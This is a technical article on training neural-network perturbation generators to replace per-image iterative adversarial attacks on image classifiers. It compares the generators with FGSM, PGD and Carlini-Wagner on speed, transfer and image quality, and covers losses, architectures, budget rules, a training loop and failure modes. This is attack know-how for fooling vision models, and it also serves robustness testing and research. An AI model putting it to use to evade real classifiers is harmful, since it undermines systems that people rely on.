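# Trained perturbation generators in place of per-image iterative adversarial attacks: speed, generalisation and image quality

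## What iterative attacks do, and what a generator replaces

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The adversarial perturbation is the small change made to the pixel values, often too small for a person to see. Researchers usually find one by running an optimiser on the image for many steps, and they start from scratch on the next image. A perturbation generator is a neural network that they train once to do the same job. After training, it produces a perturbation for any image in one forward pass, a single run through the network with no optimisation. This is attractive to people who test or train image classifiers, because they attack very large numbers of images, but whether a generator is a good replacement depends on what the optimisation steps achieve.

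Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in 2013. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the cause is mainly the linear behaviour of deep networks, whereas early guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. A linear unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with $n$, while the change to each pixel stays at $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large shift.

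### The attack problem

An attacker who could replace the whole image would defeat any classifier, so attacks are given a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which limits the size of the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three widely used measures of that size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the summed squares. L0 counts the altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three matches human perception exactly. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an L∞ budget of $\epsilon = 8$ lets every value change by up to 8. Papers that rescale pixels to the range 0 to 1 write the same budget as 8/255, or about 0.031.

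An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack has to make it predict one chosen wrong class, which is harder, especially when there are a thousand classes.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In the transfer setting, the attacker makes perturbations on an accessible model, the surrogate, and tries them on a different one, the victim. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also describes two intermediate settings, where the attacker can query the victim and sees either its scores or only its final label. The review sorts more than a hundred transfer attacks into six families, one of which is generators.

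For an untargeted white-box attack, all this comes down to one optimisation problem. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the image, $y$ its true label and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right answer. The attacker wants the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y).$$

A targeted attacker instead minimises the loss for the chosen class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that most earlier attacks amount to different ways of approximating this maximum. (The same maximisation sits inside adversarial training, which adjusts the classifier's weights to keep it low.)

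### One step, many steps, smallest change

The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues. It treats the loss as linear around $x$ and jumps straight to the corner of the budget that a linear loss would favour:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The jump is exactly optimal for logistic regression but only a guess for deep networks, though often a good enough one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Their budget was large, 0.25 on the 0–1 scale or about 64 on the 0–255 scale, and they justified this by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink.

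Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Suppose an image has three grey pixels, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 4$. Earlier steps have already changed it a little, and the gradient at the current point is (0.002, −0.05, 0.0003) per grey level.

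| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image $x$ | 100 | 150 | 252 |
| Current point $x^t$ | 106 | 147 | 253 |
| Sign of the gradient | + | − | + |
| After a step of 4 | 110 | 143 | 257 |
| After projection into the budget | 108 | 143 | 257 |
| After clipping to 0–255 | 108 | 143 | 255 |

Pixel 1 was 10 levels from its original value, so the projection pulls it back to 8. Pixel 3 is within its budget, but its value of 257 is above the maximum, so it is clipped to 255. The resulting perturbation is (+8, −7, +3), with an L∞ norm of 8 and an L2 norm of about 11. The gradient for pixel 2 is 25 times the gradient for pixel 1, yet both take a step of 4 because the step uses only the gradient's sign. To a first approximation, the loss rises by 0.205, nearly all of it from pixel 2. The next step needs a new gradient at the new point, which requires a forward pass and a backward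 pass through the classifier.

Nobody can directly check how close PGD gets to the true maximum loss, but Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points inside the budget around individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values lay close together, with no outliers. The perturbations were far apart, at nearly right angles to one another. There therefore seem to be many different perturbations of about the same quality. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from small images, but this conjecture is why PGD is a sensible yardstick for a generator in the white-box setting.

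Plain iterative attacks transfer poorly to unseen models, so beating them there is a weak test of a generator. Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs at $\epsilon = 16$, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and measured the share that each model misclassified. Single-step FGSM reached 49.2% on ResNet-50 itself, and its ten-step version, I-FGSM (PGD without the random start), reached 99.6%. On VGG-16, which neither attack had used, FGSM did better, with 54.6% against 36.5% for I-FGSM. Adding momentum, so that each step keeps part of the previous direction, raised the ten-step attack to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 99.9% on ResNet-50.

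The Carlini–Wagner attack asks a different question. Instead of the most damage within a fixed budget, it looks for the smallest change that turns the image into a chosen class $t$. In its L2 form it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot h(x+\delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\, -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$. With $\kappa = 0$ the second term drops to zero as soon as class $t$ has the top score, and from there the optimiser only shrinks the perturbation. A larger $\kappa$ demands a more confident mistake. To keep pixels valid without clipping, Carlini and Wagner write each one as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise over $w$.

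The constant $c$ sets the balance. If it is too small the attack fails, and if it is too large the perturbation is bigger than necessary, so the attack searches for the smallest value that works. The comparison of different versions of the attack used 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 optimiser steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target class. Many of those steps brought little improvement, since in 92% of cases the optimiser had come within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps. At the full 200,000 steps per image, a test set of 10,000 images would take 2 billion steps, even with only one target class per image.

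### One network in place of many optimisations

These attacks compute a perturbation for one image at a time, and none of that work carries over to the next image. Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that the running time grows linearly with the number of steps, so using more steps to strengthen an attack slows it down for every image. The crudest way to reuse work is a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that can be added to any image. Yuan and colleagues computed such patterns from 100 CIFAR-10 images at $\epsilon = 8$. On test images, one pattern cut a ResNet18's accuracy from 95.3% to 45.8%, but another left a VGG19 at 83.3%, compared with 49.4% under per-image FGSM. They attribute weak results like this to the small number of images, since universal perturbations need a lot of data.

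A generator keeps the idea of doing the work in advance and lets the pattern depend on the image. Write it as $G_\theta$, a network with weights $\theta$ whose output is a perturbation. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(f(x+G_\theta(x)),\, y\big)\Big] \quad\text{with}\quad \|G_\theta(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ for every } x.$$

The optimisation is now over $\theta$, which all images share. Each training step passes a batch of images through $G_\theta$, feeds the perturbed images to the frozen classifier, and backpropagates the loss through the classifier to update $\theta$. For each image, the best perturbation within the budget is at least as damaging as the one $G_\theta$ outputs, so the generator's average loss is at most the average of the per-image maxima. The difference between these two averages is the amortisation gap.

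*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) uses "amortised" for any method that learns to predict the solutions to a family of similar optimisation problems. The word came through statistics from accounting, where it means spreading out a cost. A fully amortised model, such as a plain generator, predicts a solution without evaluating the objective again. A semi-amortised model still takes some optimisation steps at the end.

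Amos also says that full amortisation tends to work best when the solution is predictable from the problem and consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. An MNIST perturbation has 784 values, but an ImageNet perturbation at 224×224 has 150,528, well outside that range. Predictability is also doubtful because the PGD solutions for a single image scatter widely, though this matters somewhat less for a generator, which only has to find one good solution out of many. It seems reasonable to expect a noticeable gap on large images until someone measures otherwise.

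### The style-transfer precedent

Baluja and Fischer (2017) proposed generators of this kind in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* and compared them to a recent development in artistic style transfer, the task of repainting a photograph in the style of a given picture. In 2015, Leon Gatys and colleagues did this by freezing a trained network and adjusting the image's pixels step by step until the network's internal statistics matched both the photograph's content and the painting's style. An iterative attack works the same way but with a different loss. In *Texture Networks*, Ulyanov, Lebedev and colleagues (2016) then trained a separate network to output the finished picture in one pass.

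In *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016) built a similar network that took 0.015 seconds to process a 256×256 image, against 15.86 seconds for 500 steps of optimisation. This is the thousandfold speed-up that people remember. But the network's loss only matched that of about 50 to 100 steps, so at equal quality it was closer to 100 or 200 times faster. Training it for one style took roughly four hours on one graphics card. A user would have to process about 4,500 to 9,200 pictures before the time saved over 50 to 100 steps of optimisation exceeded the training time.

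Image quality was the weak point at first. Ulyanov and colleagues found their results comparable to optimisation for some styles and less impressive for others. *Improved Texture Networks* (2017) rated the first feed-forward stylisations, including Johnson's, as worse than optimisation both by eye and by measurement. It then closed most of the gap by replacing batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values across a whole batch of images, with instance normalisation, which rescales them separately for each image. Attack generators might improve in the same way, but a small shortfall matters more for them. A slightly worse stylised picture is still usable, whereas a perturbation that raises the loss but stops just short of changing the predicted class has failed.

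### What the user gains and takes on

Once trained, the generator runs without the classifier or computing gradients. Baluja and Fischer note that this can make it faster than even FGSM, as long as the generator is not much bigger than the classifier, because FGSM needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier for every image.

In exchange, the user needs training images and a training run. Baluja and Fischer's version needs no image labels because it works from the classifier's own outputs. Their training runs against Inception ResNet v2, a large ImageNet classifier, took hours, whereas training the classifier itself takes weeks. Training a generator still requires white-box access to some classifier, and the generator is fitted to that classifier. To attack a new model, the user has to retrain the generator or hope that its perturbations transfer, whereas PGD code runs on the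 new model straight away.

Anyone thinking of swapping one for the other has four things to find out:

1. How many images must the user attack before the training run costs less than attacking each image separately?
2. How much weaker is the generator than a well-run iterative attack, on images that were not in its training set and at the same budget?
3. Do its perturbations fool models other than the surrogate, and do they do so more often than those of an iterative attack built for transfer?
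4. How visible are the perturbations, given that two of them can have the same L∞ norm and look quite different?

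## Building and training a perturbation generator

Three early papers settled most of the design of perturbation generators. Baluja and Fischer called their generators Adversarial Transformation Networks (ATNs). Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (GAP), put a hard limit on the size of the perturbation, which ATNs lacked. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (AdvGAN), added a second network that learns to tell perturbed images from real ones. Anyone building a generator today still has to choose the network's output, its architecture, its training loss and a way to keep the perturbation within the size limit.

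### Perturbation or whole image

A generator can output just the perturbation, which the user then adds to the image, or it can output the finished adversarial image. Baluja and Fischer tried both. Their perturbation variant computes

$$x' = \tanh\big(x + \mathcal{G}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the network, pixel values run from −1 to 1, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps every result inside that range. If the initial weights are small, $\mathcal{G}$ starts with small outputs, and training only has to shape them. Taken literally, though, the formula doesn't return the original image when $\mathcal{G}$ outputs zero. A white pixel, at 1, comes out as tanh(1), or about 0.76, so $\mathcal{G}$ also has to learn to undo the squashing. Poursaeed and colleagues avoid this by adding the perturbation to the image directly and clipping the sum to the valid range.

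The whole-image variant works like an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, except that the copy must also fool the classifier. Baluja and Fischer trained the same small network, with 3.4 million parameters, as both variants against Inception ResNet v2. They passed 1,000 ImageNet validation images through each generator and counted how many of the outputs the classifier assigned to the target class.

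| Output | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Whole image | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |

The whole-image variant looks much better, but the two variants weren't compared at equal distortion. Neither had a fixed distortion budget, and the perturbation networks changed less of each image, concentrating their changes along the edges or in the corners. Part of the gap may reflect how much of the image each variant could alter.

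Rebuilding the whole image also causes damage unrelated to the attack. The network shrinks the image internally and loses the exact position of edges, so it tends to blur them. Baluja and Fischer noticed that their generators put the adversarial signal in regions with many edges, where the reconstruction error would have been high anyway. In one photograph of a dog, the sky hardly changed while the outline of the face changed a lot.

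Poursaeed and colleagues considered both formulations and chose to output the perturbation because it gave them better control over its size. AdvGAN also outputs the perturbation. This argument is weaker if a hard limit is applied after the network, because both formulations then obey the same budget. For example, *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator that outputs a whole image, then clips every pixel to within ε of the original.

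### ResNet generator or U-Net

The generator's output must be the same size as its input image, and two standard designs from image-to-image translation do this. A ResNet generator shrinks the image through a few downsampling layers, processes it through several residual blocks, and enlarges it again. Each residual block adds its input to the output of its layers, so the layers only have to learn a correction. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei used this network for style transfer.

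A U-Net also shrinks and then enlarges the image, but its skip connections carry the output of the early, high-resolution layers straight to the late ones. Fine detail therefore doesn't have to pass through the narrow middle of the network, which might suit a task in which individual pixels matter.

Poursaeed and colleagues found that the ResNet generator did better than the U-Net in most of their experiments, though they give no theoretical reason. For image-dependent attacks on ImageNet classifiers, they used a ResNet generator with six blocks and a first layer of 50 filters for untargeted attacks or 57 for targeted ones. They used a U-Net for universal perturbations under an L2 budget. On semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene, the two designs performed about equally, but the U-Net took 133 milliseconds per image and the ResNet generator 336. Both are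 therefore worth trying on large images.

The ResNet generator has since become the default for attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Wu and colleagues, for instance, used the same one as the methods they compared against. This makes results easier to compare, because when two papers share an architecture, a difference in attack strength more likely comes from the loss. U-Nets are still used elsewhere. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses one in its generator for vision-language models, which take both images and text.

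The choice of layers can also affect image quality and reproducibility. Baluja and Fischer found that deconvolution layers, a common way to enlarge an image inside a network, tended to leave checkerboard patterns. *NAT*, a 2025 paper on generators that attack individual neurons, replaced the generator's reflection padding, which fills in the border by mirroring the image, because this padding can give slightly different results from run to run.

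### Keeping the output within the budget

ATNs and AdvGAN discourage large perturbations through the loss. The ATN loss contains the distance between the original and the altered image, multiplied by a weight β. AdvGAN uses a hinge, which costs nothing until the perturbation's L2 norm passes a chosen bound $c$:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

Both penalties are soft limits. Training will exceed the limit if doing so lowers the rest of the loss by enough, and neither penalty guarantees that the generator will stay within the limit on a new image. An L2 penalty also only loosely limits the largest change to any one pixel. Xiao and colleagues report their results under L∞ bounds of 0.3 on MNIST (on the 0–1 scale) and 8 on CIFAR-10, which the hinge penalty alone could not have guaranteed.

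A hard limit is a fixed operation between the network and the classifier. GAP multiplies the whole perturbation $u$ by a single number:

$$\delta = u \cdot \min\Big(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|u\|_p}\Big).$$

Rescaling limits the perturbation's L2 or L∞ norm by multiplying every value by the same factor. The factor is 1 if the perturbation is already small enough. Otherwise it is less than 1, which lowers the contrast but preserves the pattern. Clipping to the ε-box, the same projection that PGD uses, limits each value separately. Shahgir and colleagues instead use $\delta = \epsilon\tanh(h)$, where $h$ is the unbounded output. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, no further projection is necessary.

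Suppose the raw output for three mid-grey pixels is (+40, −10, +4) and ε is 10. Rescaling divides all three values by 4, because the largest is four times ε. Clipping changes only the first pixel. For the tanh version, let $h$ be the raw output divided by ε, which is (4, −1, 0.4).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | L2 norm | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | +40 | −10 | +4 | 41.4 | – |
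| After rescaling | +10 | −2.5 | +1 | 10.4 | 0.145 |
| After clipping | +10 | −10 | +4 | 14.7 | 0.521 |
| After ε·tanh | +9.99 | −7.6 | +3.8 | 13.1 | 0.402 |

The last column uses the gradient from the PGD example, (0.002, −0.05, 0.0003) per grey level, and treats the loss as linear. All three results satisfy the same L∞ budget, but clipping raises the loss about 3.6 times as much as rescaling. This is because one large value at an unimportant pixel caused rescaling to remove three quarters of the change at the important one.

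The generator adapts during training to whichever rule is applied to its output, so this doesn't make clipping the better choice at that stage. Under rescaling, the network can improve its loss by evening out its output, because any unusually large value shrinks the rest. Poursaeed and colleagues saw a related effect in their universal perturbations. With an L∞ budget, the generator spread its perturbation out to use the largest permitted change at each pixel, while with an L2 budget it put a bird-like pattern in one corner.

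The rules also pass different gradients back to the generator. Clipping passes none for a value outside the box, because a small change to that value has no effect on the result. With tanh, the gradient shrinks as the input moves away from zero but never disappears. The slope is 1 at an input of 0, 0.42 at 1 and 0.0013 at 4. Rescaling passes gradients to all the values, although making the whole output larger or smaller has no effect while it exceeds the budget.

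A final clip keeps the perturbed image between 0 and 255. It can only bring pixels closer to their original values, so it never breaks the budget. The perturbation limit has to apply to pixel values before the classifier normalises them by mean and standard deviation, or an ε of 10 will no longer mean 10 grey levels.

GAP's experiments use perturbation budgets of 10 for L∞ and 2,000 for L2 on the 0–255 scale, which are hard to compare by eye. At 224×224 pixels, a perturbation of exactly ±10 everywhere has an L2 norm of about 3,880. The L2 budget therefore allows a smaller total change, about 5 levels per value if spread evenly, but the generator can concentrate that change in fewer values.

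### Losses on the classifier's output

The attack loss determines which mistake the generator learns to cause and which images it concentrates on. ATNs minimise

$$\sum_x \Big[\beta\,\|x'-x\|_2 + \big\|f(x') - r_\alpha(f(x),t)\big\|_2\Big],$$

where $f$ outputs class probabilities and $t$ is the target class. The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second compares the classifier's output with a reranked version of its output on the clean image. To make that version, the reranking function $r_\alpha$ replaces the target's probability with α times the highest probability and then rescales all of them so that they add up to 1:

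$$r_\alpha(y,t)_k = \mathrm{norm}\begin{cases}\alpha\max_j y_j & \text{if } k=t,\\ y_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Baluja and Fischer set α to 1.5. If the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the third is the target, its value becomes 1.5 × 0.70 = 1.05. After rescaling, the desired output is about (0.36, 0.10, 0.54), which puts the target first and keeps the other two in order.

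A simpler training target would be (0, 0, 1), but that is about twice as far from the original output as the reranked target (1.16 against 0.56 in L2 distance), and reaching it would usually take a larger change to the image. On MNIST, with reranking and the weight β at 0.001, the simplest of three ATNs made the classifier choose the target class for 95.9% of images, and the original class came second in 95.3% of those cases. Raising β to 0.010 lowered the success rate to 69.1% but kept the digits closer to the originals.

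Reranking puts the target class only slightly ahead of the original, so a small later change to the image or the classifier could undo the attack. Even when the classifier is certain of the original class, the desired output gives the target only 0.6 and the original 0.4.

GAP leaves distance to the hard limit and trains only on the attack. For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues used either of two losses:

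$$L_{\text{true}} = -\log H\big(f(x'),\,y\big), \qquad L_{\text{least}} = \log H\big(f(x'),\,k_{ll}(x)\big).$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct class is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives it. $L_{\text{true}}$ falls as the true class $y$ becomes less likely. Minimising $L_{\text{least}}$ pushes the prediction towards $k_{ll}(x)$, the class with the lowest predicted probability for the clean image, which favours gross errors over confusion between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. $L_{\text{least}}$ also works without labels. The two losses gave competitive results. The targeted loss, $\log H(f(x'), t)$, has the same form with a fixed class $t$.

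The outer logarithm changes which images most influence the training. The table shows how strongly one image pushes on the raw score of its true class, with and without the logarithm.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy $H$ | Push when the loss is $-H$ | Push when the loss is $-\log H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.21 |

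Without the logarithm, images that the classifier confidently gets right have little influence on training, and images that already fool it have the most. The logarithm reverses this. In the targeted loss it has the opposite, less welcome effect, which can be seen by reading the first column as the probability of the target class. An image that has almost reached the target still has nearly full influence, while an image far from it has about a fifth of that.

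All of this assumes that the code takes the logarithm separately for each image, as the formula does. If the code instead takes the logarithm of the batch's average cross-entropy, the logarithm only rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and an optimiser such as Adam largely cancels out that rescaling.

AdvGAN's attack loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$, is the term $h$ from the Carlini–Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$, averaged over the training images. It measures how far the target class's raw score falls below the highest other score. An image that already fools the classifier therefore adds nothing to the loss, so again the images may fool it by only a thin margin. Poursaeed and colleagues found that a loss on raw scores worked best for one classifier, Inception. Many later generators are trained with losses on the classifier's internal features instead of its output, which Wang and colleagues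 rate as highly effective for transfer.

### Does a discriminator help?

AdvGAN's second network, the discriminator $D$, comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce realistic images by competing against a network that tries to spot the fakes. $D$ outputs its estimate of the probability that an image is unperturbed. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

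$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x+G(x))\big).$$

The generator's full loss is a weighted sum,

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{hinge}},$$

in which the first term causes the mistake, the second makes the result look like an ordinary image, and the third holds down the L2 norm.

Xiao and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on MNIST, with a bound of 0.3 each time. The full loss had a success rate of 98.3%. Removing the discriminator lowered it to 91.1%, and also replacing the hinge with a plain L2 penalty, to resemble the ATN loss, lowered it to 86.2%.

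The difference between the hinge and the plain penalty is easy to explain. A plain penalty keeps pulling the perturbation towards zero even when it is well inside the budget, which wastes some of the change allowed. (The 86.2% is not a fair score for ATNs themselves, since this version had no reranking.)

The gain from the discriminator is harder to explain, because the realism term limits how the attack can change the pixels. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's high success rates may come from its examples being closer to real images, but the ablation doesn't test that explanation.

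Poursaeed and colleagues, by contrast, combined their attack loss with a discriminator's loss and called the results sub-optimal, though they give no figures. They were training a generator to produce universal perturbations for ImageNet classifiers, and this generator receives a fixed random pattern instead of an image.

The evidence is therefore one ablation on small greyscale images of digits on one side, and one sentence about a different kind of perturbation on the other. Neither shows what a discriminator would do for image-dependent attacks on large photographs under a hard L∞ limit. Training without one, as Wu and colleagues do, seems the sensible starting point, since a discriminator adds a second network, another loss weight and a new way for training to fail. Someone who cares mostly about appearance has more reason to try one.

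### The training loop

With these choices made, the loop is short. The version below uses a generator that outputs perturbations and GAP's untargeted loss.

```
load the classifier f
switch f to evaluation mode and freeze its weights
create the generator G with small random weights

for each batch of images x with labels y:      # pixels from 0 to 255
    u     = G(x)                               # raw output
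    delta = u * min(1, eps / max|u|)           # separately for each image
            # or: delta = clip(u, -eps, eps)
            # or: delta = eps * tanh(u / eps)
    x_adv = clip(x + delta, 0, 255)
    p     = f(normalise(x_adv))                # class probabilities
    loss  = mean(-log(cross_entropy(p, y)))    # log for each image
    compute the gradient of loss through f and into G
    update the weights of G with Adam

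save G
```

Freezing the classifier takes two precautions. The optimiser must receive only the generator's weights, although the gradient must still pass through the classifier to reach them. The classifier must also be in evaluation mode. Otherwise its batch-normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the data they process, will adjust to the perturbed images, and the generator will train against a different classifier from the one it is meant to attack.

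A version with a discriminator adds a step to each pass. The code first updates $D$ on a batch of clean and perturbed images with $G$ fixed, then updates $G$ with $D$ fixed.

Early training settings varied widely. Baluja and Fischer trained their ImageNet generators with a learning rate of 0.0001 for 6,400 steps of 20 images each, which covers only a tenth of the training set. Xiao and colleagues used batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001.

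Recent papers have largely converged on the same training setup. Wu and colleagues make a single pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0002. *NAT* (2025) uses the same optimiser, learning rate and training set, with batches of 16 images and ε set to 10, the perturbation limit used in several earlier papers. At that batch size, one pass takes about 80,000 updates.

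*NAT* also sets Adam's first averaging constant to 0.5 instead of the usual 0.9, so the optimiser averages gradients over roughly the last 2 batches rather than the last 10. This setting is common in GAN training. These values are a reasonable place to start, though they are popular partly because researchers reuse each other's set-up to keep comparisons fair.

### How training goes wrong

A generator trained with a distance penalty can learn to copy its input, because an exact copy has a distance of zero. This happens when the penalty's weight, β, is too large, and Baluja and Fischer designed the output term partly to prevent it. During training, the distance term falls steadily while the classifier's predictions stay as they were on the clean images. Milder cases affect only some classes. With β at 0.010 on MNIST, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that their generator could turn into a 1, but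 the problem disappeared at 0.005 and 0.001. Lowering β is the simplest remedy. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the perturbation's size removes the cause, because making the perturbation smaller then no longer reduces the loss.

Low success on a single class can be harder to diagnose. A much larger perturbation ATN, with 234 million parameters, did no better on volcano than the one that scored 0.2%. It scored 0.0% on that class and between 79% and 86% on the other three, even though Baluja and Fischer had tuned the learning rate and loss weights on volcano. Whole-image networks with the same settings reached 87% to 91%. Checking every target class is safer than trusting an average. A generator can also have a good success rate while adding nearly the same pattern to every image, as both kinds of perturbation ATN did.

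The generator can also saturate. If its raw output grows far beyond the budget, clipping blocks the gradient for most pixels, or tanh reduces it to almost nothing, so the loss stops improving early. Raw values of several hundred grey levels with a budget of 10, together with a flat loss, point to saturation. Many pixels at exactly ±ε are not enough to diagnose it, because a strong L∞ perturbation often has them too. Smaller initial weights in the last layer or a lower learning rate usually help.

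Rescaling can fail in a similar way when a few extreme pixels reach ε and the rest barely change, which leaves the average change tiny. In the three-pixel example, the average absolute change was 4.5 after rescaling and 8 after clipping, and the difference can be far greater with 150,528 values. Logging both the average and the maximum change will reveal the problem.

If the discriminator improves too quickly and confidently recognises every perturbed image, $\log(1 - D(x+G(x)))$ becomes nearly flat with respect to the discriminator's raw score, and the generator gets almost no gradient for making its images more realistic. The discriminator's accuracy then stays close to 100%, or the attack loss swings up and down as each network overcorrects for changes in the other. Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which earlier work on GANs had found more stable. A squared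 error on the raw score keeps growing with the distance from the desired value, so a perturbed image that the discriminator easily recognises still produces a useful gradient. Xiao and colleagues add that the hinge on the perturbation's norm can also stabilise training. If neither works, training with $\lambda_1$ set to zero shows whether the discriminator is the cause, and the resulting generator may be good enough.

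## Making one generator cover many target classes

A targeted ATN or GAP generator can aim only at the class fixed in its training loss, whereas an iterative attack can switch to a new class as soon as the user changes the label in its loss. Poursaeed and colleagues report an average success rate of 89.1% against Inception-v3 at ε = 10 for ten sampled ImageNet classes. Covering all 1,000 classes in the same way would take 1,000 training runs and 1,000 stored networks.

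The obvious remedy is to make the target class $c$ a second input and to vary it during training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c}\Big[H\big(f(x+G_\theta(x,c)),\,c\big)\Big] \quad\text{with}\quad \|G_\theta(x,c)\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, as in GAP's targeted loss. Each training image gets a random target class, so the generator may have to make the classifier label the same photograph as a zebra in one pass and a volcano in the next. The user picks the target class at attack time, as with PGD.

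### How the class enters the network

*CAG* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) includes the target class in the generator's input. The generator is a U-Net, and for every class it learns a one-channel picture the size of the input image. Its six-channel input consists of the image's three colour channels, the learned pictures for the target class and the true class, and a class activation map, which is a heat map of the areas a classifier relied on for the true class. During training, each image gets a random target from all the wrong classes, and backpropagation updates the two class pictures along with the U-Net's weights. On CIFAR-10, the pictures started out random, and by the end of training those of similar classes, such as car and truck, had moved close together.

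The sixth channel is meant to concentrate the perturbation on the object, where defences that alter the background can't remove it. Computing the map for this channel requires the image's true label and a pass through a classifier. The extra pass reduces the speed-up over PGD, which Phan and colleagues claim is at least 500 times.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, instead insert the class halfway through a ResNet generator. A small mapping network turns the class label into a vector. The generator's downsampling layers turn the image into a stack of feature maps, and the code copies the class vector to every position and appends it to that stack. The remaining layers process the combination, and ε·tanh keeps the output within the budget. Each extra class adds only one column of weights to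 the mapping network, whereas in CAG it adds 50,176 numbers at 224×224 pixels. CAG still takes up only 222 MB for all 1,000 classes, including 192 MB for the class pictures, compared with about 30 GB for 1,000 separate U-Nets.

Yang and colleagues found that their generator performed worse as they added target classes, which they attributed to the limited capacity of one network. Adding classes also leaves less training for each one. With batches of 32 images and 8 possible targets, each class appears four times per batch on average. With 50 targets, each appears less than once per batch, and with 1,000, about once every 31 batches.

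Their solution for ImageNet is a compromise of 20 generators with 50 classes each. The grouping matters, because a generator trained on similar classes converged worse and transferred worse than one trained on dissimilar ones. To measure similarity, they use the weights in the classifier's last layer, where each class has its own vector. They then draw the groups with a determinantal point process, which picks a set with a probability proportional to the determinant of its matrix of similarities. For two classes with similarity $s$, this is

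$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1-s^2.$$

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.19, and a pair with a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.99, so the dissimilar pair is about five times as likely. Similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, will therefore usually end up in different generators.

### What sharing costs per class

Both papers compared their shared generator with separate networks for the same few classes. As baselines, Phan and colleagues trained GAP generators, and Yang and colleagues trained CD-AP, an earlier design that also needs one network per class. The table shows average success rates per target class.

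| Classes tested | Surrogate | White-box: separate | White-box: shared | Unseen models: separate | Unseen models: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (CAG) | Three models at once | 98.1% | 97.7% | 85.7% | 94.6% |
| 8 (Yang) | Inception-v3 | 94.2% | 93.4% | 45.1% | 51.1% |
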